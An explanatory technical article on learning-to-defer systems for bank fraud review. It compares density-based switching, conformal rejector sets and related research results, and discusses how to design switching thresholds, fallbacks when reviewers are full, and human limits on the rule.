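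The decision changes only because the system moves the analyst's estimate towards the analyst's average. If it shrank both logits towards zero, they would be 0.3 and 0.2 at a density score of 0.1, and the model would still be ahead, at 0.57 to 0.55, because multiplying two logits by the same positive number never changes which is larger. Using the average assumes that analysts keep their usual accuracy on unfamiliar cases while the model loses its own. Pearson's thesis describes this use of the average as a heuristic. The average comes from the familiar applications that the new one doesn't resemble, so it may be much too high.

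With no limit on review slots, density-softmax treats completely unfamiliar cases much like the hard switch does. At a density score of 0, the model's estimate is 0.5, so the case goes to the analyst with the best average, provided that average is above 0.5. The two methods differ more for partly familiar cases, where the hard switch can put two almost identical applications under different policies because of a tiny difference in density. Density-softmax avoids this jump, but it also adjusts the estimates for ordinary applications whose density score is somewhat below 1. In Pearson's fraud data, this was a minor problem because the scores stayed close to 1 for familiar applications.

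Unequal error costs change what the neutral value of 0.5 means. In the earlier cost example, training gives fraud cases a weight of 1 and honest cases a weight of 0.057, so a weighted probability of 0.5 corresponds to an actual fraud probability of about 5.4%, where accepting and declining have the same expected cost. The analyst's average in the formula above gives every error equal weight, so a bank that uses cost weights should apply them to this average too.

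### When unfamiliar cases stay with the model

Density-softmax can leave an unfamiliar application with the model when review slots are scarce. Suppose the bank has one slot left. Deferring the unfamiliar application above would raise the estimated chance of a correct decision from 0.57 to 0.81, a gain of 0.24. Deferring a second, familiar application would raise it from 0.60 to 0.90, a gain of 0.30. The familiar application therefore gets the slot, whereas the hard switch would have reserved it for the unfamiliar one.

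Pearson's thesis suggests letting the model's estimated chance of being right approach zero, instead of 0.5, when uncertainty is high. If the estimate for the unfamiliar application were 0.10, deferring it would gain 0.71, and that application would get the slot.

But 0.10 would no longer be a sensible estimate of the model's accuracy. With two labels, a model that was right only 10% of the time would be right 90% of the time if the bank reversed its answers. The change gives unfamiliar cases priority. A bank may want this if a person must review those cases, or if it thinks errors on them are especially serious. If it only wants as many correct decisions as possible, the familiar application should get the slot unless 0.57 overstates the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar one.

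### Uncertainty about who should decide

A rejector can also be unreliable on familiar cases, for example because it learned from too few of the analysts' decisions. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) therefore applies conformal prediction to the rejector. The rejector can then produce a set of options or an interval instead of choosing either the model or the expert.

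To build such a set in a simplified example, the bank collects past applications for which it knows the true outcome, the model's answer and an analyst's answer. It keeps the applications that only one of the two got right, because choosing between the model and the analyst made no difference on the rest. For each, it records 1 minus the rejector's score for whichever one was right. If 90% of these values are at most 0.6, the set for a new application contains every option with a score of at least 0.4. The set contains only the analyst if the rejector gives the analyst 0.9 and the model 0.1, but it contains both if the scores are 0.55 and 0.45.

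An interval can give similar information. If the analyst's chance of being right could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85 and the model's is 0.70, either might be the better choice.

When both options remain, the system can abstain or ask for a consensus. Fang and Nalisnick tested both responses in a 2024 workshop version of their paper. Abstaining leaves the application undecided, so the bank would need another step, such as asking the applicant for more documents. Under a consensus rule, the system gets answers from both the model and the analyst and uses their shared answer if they agree.

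Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the analyst 72%, and their errors are independent. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28 = 58.8% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 0.504 / 0.588 ≈ 86% of cases. If the bank decides only when they agree, it would decide about 59 of 100 applications, with 8 errors, and leave 41 undecided. Sending all 100 to the analyst would give 28 errors. If the same forged documents fool both the model and the analyst, agreement is weaker evidence of a correct decision than this calculation suggests.

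In the workshop version, abstention and consensus both improved on ordinary L2D on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Fang and Nalisnick later reported safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech recognition. We should expect some improvement when a system may leave difficult cases undecided. A stricter test would compare abstentions based on the rejector's uncertainty with an equal number based on the model's confidence, and check whether the first group catches more errors.

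Uncertainty about who should decide sometimes does little harm. If the model's true accuracy on a case is 0.70 and the analyst's is 0.72, choosing the model loses only two correct decisions per hundred such cases. Asking both would usually be a poor use of the analyst's time here, but it makes more sense when the accuracy estimates are imprecise and the real difference could be large.

Conformal sets for the rejector don't solve the problem of unfamiliar cases, because their guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration data. If an overconfident rejector gave the model a score of 0.95 on an application from the partner's app, the set would contain only the model, just as it would for a familiar application with the same score.

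### How the methods differ

The methods use similar tools to measure different things, and a case that triggers one may not affect another.

| Method | What it is uncertain about | What it does when uncertainty is high |
|---|---|---|
| Label sets (Bary and colleagues) | Which label is correct | Sends the case to an expert |
| Hard switch (Pearson and colleagues) | Whether the case resembles past cases with any label | Stops using L2D and sends the case to an expert |
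| Density-softmax in L2D (Pearson and colleagues) | How far to trust the estimates for the model and for each expert | Moves the model's estimate towards 0.5 and each expert's towards their average, then compares them |
| Rejector sets (Fang and Nalisnick) | Whether the model or the expert should decide | Abstains, or gets both answers and looks for agreement |

Suppose the bank's model has always decided applications from students automatically. The training data contain thousands of these applications with known outcomes, but one analyst has never reviewed any. The hard switch measures density in the data on labels, so it does not flag these applications as unusual, and L2D uses an estimate of that analyst's accuracy based on almost no evidence. Density-softmax has a separate density model for each analyst, so it can move only the estimate of that analyst's accuracy towards their average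 and leave the model's estimate nearly unchanged.

Neither density method helps much when the rejector is poorly fitted on familiar applications, because every density score may be close to 1 while the estimates of analysts' accuracy are wrong. Conformal sets for the rejector can reveal this problem if the calibration data include enough of the analysts' decisions.

A bank could combine the methods by checking density first and using a rejector set only for applications that pass. The application from the partner's app would go straight to an analyst, while a familiar application could get two opinions if it is unclear who should decide it. But both checks would use the same 40 review slots. If 25 applications a day fail the density check, only 15 slots remain for second opinions and for the ordinary cases that L2D defers to an analyst.

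## Does switching policies reduce costly errors?

In the main experiment so far, switching reduced the cost of errors most when unfamiliar cases were easy to recognise and the model was badly wrong about them. Otherwise the benefit was smaller, and under one kind of noise it disappeared. In a 2026 journal article, Pearson and colleagues reported that both of their methods, the hard switch and density-softmax, beat existing approaches to fraud detection. The figures below come from Pearson's October 2024 thesis and may differ from those in the article.

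### The experiment

The data are a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real fraud-detection data and spread over eight months. About 1% are fraudulent. Pearson trained an alert model on the first three months and used it to flag suspicious applications from month four onwards. It flagged about 29,000, of which 12% were fraudulent, and missed about half of all fraud. The experiment uses only the flagged applications. The classifier and the models of analysts' accuracy were trained on months four to six. Month seven was used for validation and conformal calibration, and month eight for testing.

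To imitate a change in conditions, Pearson randomly altered 20% of the test applications. Low, medium and high noise change every type of field, while numerical and categorical noise each change only one type. Under high noise, the random amount added to a numerical field has a standard deviation twice that of the field. If applicants' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, about a third of the altered ages would move by more than 24 years unless they hit a limit. Each categorical field has a 50% chance of switching to another value, so a yes-or-no field no longer carries any information about the original answer.

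The 500 scenarios combine these five kinds of noise with teams of one to five simulated analysts, deferral rates from 10% to 50%, and four amounts of data on the analysts' past decisions. The data cover each analyst's decisions on all, a fifth, a twentieth or a fortieth of the training applications. A missed fraud has a cost of 1 and a false alarm has a cost of 0.056.

Pearson compared the two methods with three baselines:

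- L2D uses the one-vs-all method without any adjustment for density.
- Rejection learning sets α so that the number of empty prediction sets matches the number of review slots. It gives those applications to analysts at random.
- Random assignment fills the same number of slots with randomly chosen applications.

The rejection-learning baseline therefore defers novel cases, not cases where the model has low confidence. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary confidence threshold like Chow's.

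### Costs under each kind of noise

The table gives average costs per 100 alerts, with 95% intervals over five runs. All results are for five analysts, a 40% deferral rate and records on a fifth of the training applications. A cost of 5 is equivalent to five missed frauds.

| Noise | Random | Rejection learning | L2D | Density-softmax | Hard switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 5.25 ± 0.06 | 5.36 ± 0.32 | 5.07 ± 0.46 | 4.93 ± 0.39 | 5.06 ± 0.28 |
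| Categorical | 5.31 ± 0.23 | 5.23 ± 0.10 | 5.07 ± 0.21 | 4.80 ± 0.07 | 4.81 ± 0.13 |
| Low | 5.70 ± 0.19 | 5.39 ± 0.22 | 5.55 ± 0.27 | 5.17 ± 0.10 | 5.18 ± 0.13 |
| Medium | 6.04 ± 0.18 | 5.71 ± 0.22 | 5.84 ± 0.15 | 5.41 ± 0.17 | 5.25 ± 0.14 |
| High | 6.08 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 0.18 | 5.48 ± 0.09 | 4.83 ± 0.21 |

Under high noise, the hard switch's average cost was 18% lower than L2D's and 16% lower than rejection learning's, and its interval didn't overlap with any other. For a bank with 200 alerts a day, the difference from L2D would equal the cost of about two missed frauds a day. Under medium noise, the hard switch still had a clearly lower average cost than L2D and rejection learning, but its interval overlapped with density-softmax's. Under numerical noise, all five intervals overlapped, and rejection learning had a higher average cost than random assignment.

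### Why the benefit varies

Noise made the classifier's estimates much less reliable. On unaltered test alerts, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fraudulent application above a random honest one, was 0.68, and its ECE was 5.6%. On applications altered by high noise, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the ECE was 36.2%. L2D kept using these estimates to decide who should handle each case.

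The next table shows how this damage and the share of cases the switch flagged relate to costs for five analysts with full records and a 40% deferral rate.

| Noise | AUC, altered cases | ECE, altered cases | Share of all alerts flagged as novel | L2D cost | Hard switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 0.60 | 19.0% | 1.4% | 4.99 | 4.69 |
| Numerical | 0.57 | 17.8% | 9.2% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
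| Low | 0.59 | 25.3% | 3.2% | 5.20 | 4.93 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 33.5% | 9.7% | 5.71 | 5.12 |
| High | 0.50 | 36.2% | 16.9% | 5.74 | 4.57 |

Under high noise, the switch flagged nearly 17% of alerts, close to the 20% that Pearson had altered, and most of the flagged alerts were altered. It took these cases away from a model whose estimates for them were little better than guesses, and used L2D for the rest, where the estimates were sounder. This explains how the switch could beat both L2D and rejection learning.

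However, recognising an unfamiliar case helps only if L2D would have assigned it badly. The switch flagged almost the same share of alerts under numerical noise as under medium noise. Compared with L2D, it saved 0.59 per 100 alerts under medium noise but nothing under numerical noise, where the classifier had lost much less of its accuracy and calibration.

The result for categorical noise is harder to explain. The switch flagged only 1.4% of alerts, so it caught at most 7% of the altered ones, but it saved 0.30 compared with L2D. If L2D had left all the flagged cases to the model, the model had accepted them all, and 12% were fraudulent, the missed frauds would have cost about 0.17. Even avoiding all of them would therefore explain little more than half of the saving. Some of the saving probably comes from Pearson's optimiser, which gives less weight to estimates for cases that look somewhat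 unfamiliar. This can change who decides cases the switch doesn't flag.

Pearson's extended results give costs for 240 of the 500 scenarios. The hard switch had a lower average cost than L2D in all 96 scenarios with medium or high noise. Under numerical noise, L2D had a lower cost in 24 of 48 scenarios and the hard switch in 21, with three ties.

Density-softmax did about as well as the hard switch under the weaker kinds of noise but worse under high noise. Pearson attributes this to the method's neutral estimate of 0.5, which leaves some unfamiliar cases with the model. The adjustment may also have been too weak. It reduced the classifier's ECE on high-noise cases only from 36.2% to 30.1%, and it raised the ECE on unaltered cases from 5.6% to 7.6%.

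Whether density-softmax is better calibrated than L2D also depends on the deferral rate. Pearson measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the estimates for whichever decision-maker each system chose. At a 20% deferral rate, density-softmax had a lower average ECE than L2D under every kind of noise, for example 3.9% against 5.4% under high noise. At 40%, L2D was better calibrated under low, medium and high noise, and the two were almost equal under the other kinds.

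### When L2D beats rejection learning

Neither fixed policy was better in every scenario. Pearson reports that L2D beat rejection learning in 94% of 72 scenarios with low, categorical or numerical noise and a deferral rate of 40% or 50%. Under medium and high noise, Pearson reports that rejection learning won 78% of the time, but the published averages show it winning in 72 of 96 scenarios, or 75%.

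Splitting the published results by deferral rate shows that the crossover depends on review capacity as well as noise.

| Deferral rate | L2D cheaper, low, categorical or numerical noise | L2D cheaper, medium or high noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 of 36 (1 tie) | 0 of 24 |
| 30% | 36 of 36 | 0 of 24 |
| 40% or 50% | 67 of 72 (1 tie) | 23 of 48 (1 tie) |

When noise is strong and review slots are few, altered applications can fill most of the slots. Rejection learning finds many of these applications, and the simulated analysts do much better on them than the model does. With more slots, rejection learning also has to defer ordinary applications, and it picks the least typical ones regardless of whether an analyst would improve on the model. L2D can pick the ones where an analyst is likely to help. When noise is weak, the density score often misses the altered applications, so rejection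 learning loses its main advantage.

The bank in the running example has five analysts and a 20% deferral rate. With records on a fifth of the training applications and high noise, the cost was 5.37 for the hard switch, 5.66 for rejection learning and 6.33 for L2D. Rejection learning alone therefore achieved about 70% of the hard switch's saving over L2D. Under medium noise, its cost was slightly lower than the hard switch's, at 5.73 against 5.81. A bank with this little capacity could get much of the benefit from a simple novelty filter.

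L2D may also have been an unusually weak baseline at this deferral rate. In all 15 combinations of noise and team size with published results, its cost was higher with full records on the analysts than with only a fortieth of them. With five analysts and high noise, for example, the cost was 6.37 with full records and 6.13 with a fortieth. More information about analysts should normally improve assignments, so some of the apparent benefit of switching at 20% may come from a problem in this version of L2D.

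### Simulated analysts who already know the answer

The experiment can't show that people are better than models at novel cases, because that advantage is largely built into the simulation. Each simulated analyst starts with the correct label and changes it with a probability that depends on the application's fields and the alert model's score. An analyst with a 20% chance of error on an application therefore gives the correct answer 80% of the time, even if the application contains little information about what the correct answer is.

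Adding noise to the form doesn't change the correct label. If the simulation calculates error probabilities from the original fields, noise has no effect on the analysts. If it uses the altered fields, noise can raise or lower an analyst's chance of error, but the simulation still generates the analyst's decision from the correct label. The classifier has only the altered form, and so would a real analyst, unless they could get other information, for instance by phoning the applicant.

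The analysts also have an advantage even without noise, because Pearson set their average cost to match the classifier's cost on its training data, about 4 per 100 alerts, and models usually do worse on new data. Pearson says that, as expected, noise and drift affect the classifier more than the analysts at test time.

The results therefore depend on analysts keeping most of their accuracy on unfamiliar cases. If they did no better than the model on the 17 alerts in 100 that the switch flagged under high noise, sending them those cases would save nothing. It would also use up 17 of the 40 review slots, leaving L2D fewer for the familiar applications where analysts do help.

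*A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* reports that a related set of 50 simulated fraud analysts were about as consistent as real experts and agreed with one another about as often. This doesn't show how real analysts would handle an unfamiliar fraud scheme. In the same benchmark, the ranking of L2D methods varied significantly with the analysts available, which is a reason for caution about an experiment that draws every team from one pool of 15.

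### Artificial noise and small differences

Random noise changes each field independently, so an altered application may combine an age, an employment status and a credit limit that rarely occur together, which helps a density score recognise it as unfamiliar. A real fraud scheme, however, can produce applications whose fields fit together. The experiment doesn't deliberately change the correct answers for familiar-looking applications, so it doesn't test the switch against a fraud ring that copies an ordinary profile.

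Pearson also added the noise after the alert model had flagged the applications. In practice, a change in applications would affect the alert model too, and some new kinds of fraud would never reach the deferral system.

Each of the 500 scenarios alters at least some of the test applications. The results therefore don't show how much harm switching does when there is no added change and every flagged case is a false alarm about novelty. Under numerical noise, where switching often brought no benefit, some of the flags may have done more harm than good.

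With only five runs per scenario, small differences between methods are uncertain. Pearson's extended results include the low-noise scenario from the first table but report different average costs for it. L2D averages 5.26 instead of 5.55, and rejection learning averages 5.42 instead of 5.39, which reverses their order. L2D's change of 0.29 is larger than many of the differences between methods.

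Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. If both methods handle the same applications with the same analysts in each run, the difference within each run is more informative than two separate intervals. Having many scenarios doesn't solve the problem either, because they all use alerts from the same month and analysts from the same pool.

The advantage of the hard switch under high noise is better supported. The hard switch had a lower average cost than every baseline in all 48 published high-noise scenarios, usually by much more than the variation between runs. The main doubt is whether the analysts and the noise in those scenarios are realistic.

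### Would declining every alert cost less?

The experiment has no baseline that declines every flagged application. Such a policy would miss no fraud among the alerts, so its only cost would be 0.056 for each honest applicant it declined. At the 12% fraud rate across months four to eight, that comes to 88 × 0.056 ≈ 4.9 per 100 alerts, without any human review. Only three of the 25 average costs in the first table are lower.

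The fraud rate in the test month may have differed from 12%, but the cost of declining every applicant could never exceed 5.6, even if all of them were honest. L2D cost more than that under medium and high noise (5.84 and 5.89). Some of the savings from switching are therefore measured against a policy that did worse than declining everyone.

The cost ratio explains this result. Pearson derived the ratio, 0.056, from the alert model's cut-off of 0.0526, at which accepting and declining an application have the same expected cost. Above that cut-off, declining has the lower expected cost if the alert score is accurate. But few banks would want to turn away 88 honest applicants to stop 12 frauds, so this ratio may understate the harm of a false alarm. Pearson tested only this ratio and suggests trying others. A higher cost for false alarms could change the savings and the ranking of methods.

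### Evidence from other settings

Related studies cover parts of the problem, but they don't test a switch between L2D and rejection learning. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated fraud review for Brazil's instant-payment system, where transfers are irreversible and go through if nobody resolves their alerts in time. They compared a rule with fixed alert and block thresholds to one that accounts for the analysts' queue. The fixed rule had an advantage with a full team, but halving the team removed it. The change was in the same direction in all 20 paired runs, which used the same random seeds for both rules.

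This supports the idea that the best policy depends on review capacity, although neither rule uses novelty to choose a policy. An exploratory test suggested that the queue-aware rule would perform better with two-thirds of the team, but ten independent runs didn't confirm it.

Malware detection can test deferral under changes that happened over time instead of added noise. *DRMD* (2025) describes an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that either classifies an Android app or rejects it for manual labelling. The evaluation follows the order in which the apps appeared, so the agent must handle later changes in malware. However, the agent learns a single policy for classifying and rejecting apps, and doesn't choose between policies that model the human and policies that don't.

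The tests of rejector sets by Fang and Nalisnick address cases where it is unclear who should decide, which can include entirely familiar ones.

The ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues gives more direct evidence about human review of unfamiliar data, because it used real doctors' assessments. But it used certainty thresholds throughout, so it didn't test switching from an L2D system.

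## How should the switching rule be designed?

In Pearson's fraud experiment, the value of switching depended on how far the data had shifted and how many applications the analysts could review. A bank that wants a switch therefore has to decide more than how to measure novelty, and the choices below affect one another. For example, a threshold that works with 40 review slots may flag far too many applications when there are only 15 slots.

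| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Signal | Novelty, uncertainty about who should decide, audited outcomes |
| Scope | One case, a batch, a period |
| Form | Hard cutoff, gradual blend, learned rule |
| Threshold | Fixed in advance, or chosen for each batch |
| Fallback when reviewers are full | The model decides, the case waits, automatic refusal, shorter reviews |
| Reviewer | Best average record, or best assignment for the whole batch |
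| Switching back | Same threshold, lower threshold, minimum stay |
| Authority | Who sets the limits, and what the system may adjust within them |

### The signal

The ideal signal would show when L2D is about to assign a case badly. Novelty only approximates this. If L2D would send an unfamiliar application to an analyst anyway, switching to rejection learning changes at most which analyst gets it. The rejector's uncertainty, which Fang and Nalisnick measure, is a better signal for familiar cases but can miss bad assignments of unfamiliar ones.

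A good estimate of uncertainty can also be a poor guide to which cases to defer. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) considers engineers who use a fast model to predict whether a quantity such as drag or peak stress exceeds a limit. If the model's conformal interval contains the limit, the system runs a slow but accurate simulation instead.

Suppose the bank's expected cost is lower if it declines applications with a fraud probability above 5%. One application has an estimated probability of 30%, with an interval from 10% to 50%. Another has an estimate of 6%, with an interval from 4% to 8%. The first estimate is much less certain, but the bank would decline that application anywhere in the interval. The second application is the one to check, because its interval includes probabilities on both sides of 5%.

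Tan and colleagues train their model to make intervals narrow near the limit, where width affects the decision. On six engineering datasets, this reduced simulator calls by 14% to 75% compared with standard conformal prediction at the same coverage target. Setting the widths by how much the models in a deep ensemble disagreed led to more calls. These tests treat the simulator's answer as correct, so they don't show how well the method would work with fallible analysts.

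They also warn against treating the miss rate α as an error budget. With α at 10%, at most 10% of all cases should be both wrong and unchecked, if new cases resemble the calibration data. The actual share can be much lower, because an interval can miss the true value and still lie on the correct side of the limit. A bank that picks 10% because it can tolerate errors in 10% of cases may send more cases to people than it needs to.

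One signal may not be enough if different problems need different responses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses calibrated uncertainty to separate situations where a robot is confident from ambiguous ones and ones it can't handle. The robot's operators then use human interventions to improve its abilities. At the bank, an ambiguous application might need one phone call, while a new type of document might require new training data.

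### One case, a batch or a period

Switching case by case leaves familiar applications under L2D, but each decision rests on a single score. A batch gives stronger evidence that the data have changed. If α is 2% and the data haven't changed, at most about two of 100 alerts should have empty prediction sets. One empty set is weak evidence of a change, but twelve would be very unlikely by chance.

However, switching the whole batch also changes the policy for familiar alerts. If 20 of the 100 alerts come from a new app, switching to rejection learning would lose a useful comparison between the model and the analysts on the other 80. It would be better to use the batch evidence to adjust the threshold for individual cases.

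Some evidence is available only for a whole period. Audited outcomes, for example, arrive weeks late and concern a group of past decisions. They can justify sending more applications of that kind to analysts for a month, but they can't show which of today's applications are fraudulent.

### A hard cutoff, a gradual blend or a learned rule

Pearson's hard switch uses a cutoff, and density-softmax blends gradually. A third option is to give the system the uncertainty estimate and let it learn how to respond.

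In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared this with a hand-designed switch in simulated motorway driving. They trained one driving policy only to avoid collisions and another to both avoid collisions and drive fast. A separate model predicted how close the nearest car would be a few steps later.

The switch added a margin for error to this prediction and chose the cautious policy when the result exceeded a threshold. With a target miss rate of 10%, the margin rises by nine units after a miss and falls by one after a correct prediction, so it stays level when one prediction in ten misses. The learned alternative received the prediction and the margin as inputs and used reinforcement learning to decide how to drive.

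The table shows the average time before a collision, up to 40 seconds, with the average speed in metres per second in brackets. Huang and colleagues trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and then allowed higher speeds.

| Driving rule | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 (29.0) | 19.4 (35.1) | 13.3 (36.0) |
| Learned rule | 32.2 (29.4) | 25.0 (32.1) | 20.1 (34.0) |
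| Hand-designed switch | 38.7 (24.2) | 37.8 (23.9) | 34.9 (25.3) |

With the switch, the vehicle went much longer without a collision, especially in unfamiliar conditions, though it also drove more slowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the learned rule did not learn how the margin related to its own uncertainty. This is understandable, because a system trained only in familiar conditions gets little practice using a warning about unfamiliar ones.

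Unlike a bank, the car could switch to a cautious policy that was known to reduce risk, and it could check within a few steps whether a prediction had been right. Even so, Huang and colleagues note that the hand-set threshold can be hard to tune.

### Choosing the threshold for each batch

Pearson and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by choosing α and the assignments together for each batch. A higher α gives more applications an empty set, which sends them straight to analysts. For each possible α, the system looks for the assignment with the highest total value. Giving application i to decision-maker j has the value

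- P(i, j) / w(i) if the application's set is not empty, and
- analyst j's average past accuracy if the set is empty.

P(i, j) is the L2D estimate of the chance of a correct decision, and w(i) is a weight that reduces it when there are signs of drift. The usual capacity limits apply, and the model can't decide an application whose set is empty.

The weight is essential because the model's overconfidence, which makes the switch necessary, would otherwise tend to prevent it. Suppose L2D gives the model a 0.95 chance of being right about an application from the partner's app, while the best analyst's average accuracy is 0.80. Without the weight, the application is worth 0.95 under L2D and 0.80 if the system flags it as novel, so the solver would tend to choose an α low enough to leave it with the model. With a weight of 2, the L2D value falls to 0.475 and flagging the application is better.

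The weight is based on the share of sets that are empty. Without drift, this share should be at most about α, so a larger share is a sign of drift that the bank can detect without waiting for outcomes.

Let α₀ be the smallest α at which an application's set becomes empty. The more unusual the application, the smaller its α₀. Let ρ(α) be the share of the batch with empty sets at a given α. The simplest weight is the ratio

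w = ρ(α₀) / α₀

In an example from Pearson and colleagues, 40% of the sets are empty at α = 0.2, where 20% are expected. The ratio of observed to expected is 2, so the system halves the L2D estimates for an application whose set becomes empty at that α. In the same batch, 20% of the sets are already empty at α = 0. The ratio for those applications is infinite, so the system gives their L2D estimates zero weight.

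But the 40% includes the 20% that were empty from the start. If those were all the novel applications in the batch, an application whose set becomes empty at 0.2 is probably ordinary, and halving its estimates is a mistake. The final formula therefore counts only the excess that appears at the latest step:

w = ρ(α₀) / [ ρ(α₀ − s) + s · (1 − ρ(α₀ − s)) / (1 − (α₀ − s)) ]

Here s is the step between the values of α that the system tries. The denominator is the expected share of empty sets at α₀ if no more novel cases appear. This expected share lies on a straight line from the share at the previous step to 1 at α = 1, where every set should be empty.

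Suppose s is 0.02 and 38.5% of the sets are empty at α = 0.18. The expected share at α = 0.20 is 0.385 + 0.02 × 0.615 / 0.82 = 0.40, or 40%. The actual share is also 40%, so w is 1 and the ordinary application keeps its full L2D estimates. Now suppose that in another batch no sets are empty at α = 0 and 20% are empty at α = 0.02. The expected share at α = 0.02 is 2%, so w is 10 and the estimates shrink to a tenth.

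The correction can be too weak if a second group of novel cases appears at a higher α. Suppose the share of empty sets jumps from 38% at α = 0.18 to 45% at α = 0.20, where the line predicts 39.5%. Most of the sets that became empty in that step probably come from novel cases, but w is only 0.45 / 0.395 ≈ 1.14, which lowers the estimates by 12%. The formula also does not account for chance, which can move these shares by several points in a small batch.

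### When the reviewers are full

Suppose a bank receives 100 alerts, of which 20 are novel. A detector catches 90% of the novel ones and wrongly flags 5% of the other 80, so it sends 18 + 4 = 22 cases to humans, who can review only 15. The bank needs a rule for handling the other seven.

The simplest rule is to let the model decide those seven, but the result depends on which ones they are. Say the model judges 60% of novel alerts and 90% of familiar ones correctly, while analysts correctly judge 80% of novel alerts and 85% of the familiar ones that the detector flags by mistake.

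| Who decides the 22 flagged alerts | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Analysts decide all 22, if they had the time | 17.8 |
| Analysts decide the 15 most unusual, the model decides 7 | Up to 17.4 |
| Analysts decide a random 15, the model decides 7 | 16.7 |
| The model decides all 22 | 14.4 |

The figure of 17.4 depends on the four false alarms looking less unusual than most of the novel alerts, which places them among the seven. Pearson and colleagues' method produces a similar ranking, because α must be low enough for the flagged cases to fit into the available slots. Good ranking recovers most of what the bank loses by having too few analysts.

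The seven could also wait until the next day. This works after an unusually busy day, but if every day brings 22 flagged alerts, the backlog grows by seven a day. After ten days it holds 70 cases, almost five days of work. Waiting isn't an option for an instant payment that goes through unless someone stops it.

Automatically declining all seven applicants is quick and stops any fraud among them. At the usual fraud rate of 12% and the costs in Pearson's experiment, accepting all seven has an expected cost of 0.84, while declining them all has an expected cost of 7 × 0.88 × 0.056 ≈ 0.34. But about six of the seven would be honest, and the bank would decline them only because its analysts were busy that day.

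Shorter reviews would let analysts see all 22 alerts. They could, for example, give eight a full review and spend half as long on each of the other fourteen. If the eight full reviews went to novel alerts, analysts would have to be right on about 79% of the short ones to match the 17.4 correct decisions from ranking. With full reviews, they would be right on about 81% of those same fourteen, so halving the review time would beat ranking only if it lowered accuracy by less than about two percentage points.

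All these rules except waiting use every slot for flagged cases and leave the other 78 alerts to the model, including the two novel ones that the detector missed. An analyst may improve decisions on some familiar alerts more than on the novel ones, and density-softmax would give those familiar alerts the slots first.

### Which human gets the case

The available analyst with the best average record may be more useful on a familiar application than on one with an empty set, even though they are the obvious choice for the latter. The solver that Pearson and colleagues use allows for this because it optimizes over the whole batch.

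But the solver can't tell which analyst suits which novel application, since it uses the same average for all of them. The method of Bary and colleagues has the same limitation, because an empty set has no labels for comparing the experts. Information outside the records may be more useful. If one analyst has worked with the foreign identity documents that the partner's app accepts, a manager can send those applications to that analyst without waiting for statistics.

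### When to switch back

A bank needs a rule for switching back if it changes policy for a whole batch or period, but not if the system tests each application separately. In the first case, using the same threshold to switch in both directions can cause problems.

de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, illustrate the problem with a point moving along a line. One policy moves it to −1, the other to +1, and a supervisor picks whichever target seems closer. Near zero, a small measurement error makes the supervisor choose the wrong side. The point crosses zero, the next error sends it back, and it can keep going back and forth without reaching either target. Engineers call this chattering.

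Suppose the bank uses a more cautious policy whenever at least 10% of the day's alerts look novel. Over ten days the share is 8, 11, 9, 12, 9, 11, 8, 6, 7 and 5%. With one threshold at 10%, the bank changes policy six times in the first week. If it enters the cautious policy at 10% but leaves only when the share falls below 7%, it changes twice, on days two and eight. If it keeps the single threshold but must stay in each policy for at least five days, it also changes twice, on days two and seven.

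The gap between the two thresholds should be larger than the normal daily variation in the signal. Otherwise, random changes can still push the signal across both. However, a wide gap also keeps the cautious policy in force after conditions have improved, which uses up review time.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds for robots that learn from a human supervisor. It measures the supervisor's burden as the time spent switching plus the time spent controlling the robot. Suppose a switch takes five units of time, an action takes one, and each intervention involves two switches. Ten interventions of two actions each take 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 units. Two interventions of ten actions each take 4 × 5 + 20 = 40 units for the same number of actions.

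In one study, a robot asks for help when it predicts a large difference between its own action and the supervisor's. It takes back control only when the actual difference between their actions falls below a stricter threshold. In three simulated tasks, this method switched 60% less often on average than one with a single threshold, with similar performance. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, the two-threshold method needed more actions from the supervisor, so it saves time only when each switch takes long enough to outweigh those extra actions.

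A bank could also decide when to switch back by comparing the model's predictions with its analysts' decisions. While analysts decide the applications from the new app, the model can make predictions on the same cases without acting on them. High agreement for several weeks would be better evidence for switching back than a fall in the novelty score, though the bank should also check outcomes in case both miss the same forgeries.

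A fixed minimum stay is simple, but no length is right for every situation. In tests with four targets, de Priester and Sanfelice found that a fixed stay sometimes left the system trapped between them. Their method predicts how the system will move and ends the stay early if another policy is about to become clearly better. With this method, the system reached a target from every starting point they tried. Noise can still cause chattering if the maximum stay is too short, and the system may persist with an inferior policy if it is too long.

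The bank has no comparable model of how fraudsters will behave, so it would probably have to use a fixed stay. It could require the stay only before leaving the cautious policy, so that the stay would not delay its response to a new threat. Research on learning from partial feedback also provides bounds on the total loss when every switch adds to that loss.

### Who may change the rule

A system that chooses α for each batch is already changing its own switching rule. This is acceptable if the bank only wants more correct decisions. If a law or internal policy requires a person to review novel applications, someone outside the system has to set a minimum α so that the solver can't go below it when the analysts are busy.

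*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a tolerance for risk instead of a technical threshold. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and uses its data to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it, which results in a gradual blend of the two.

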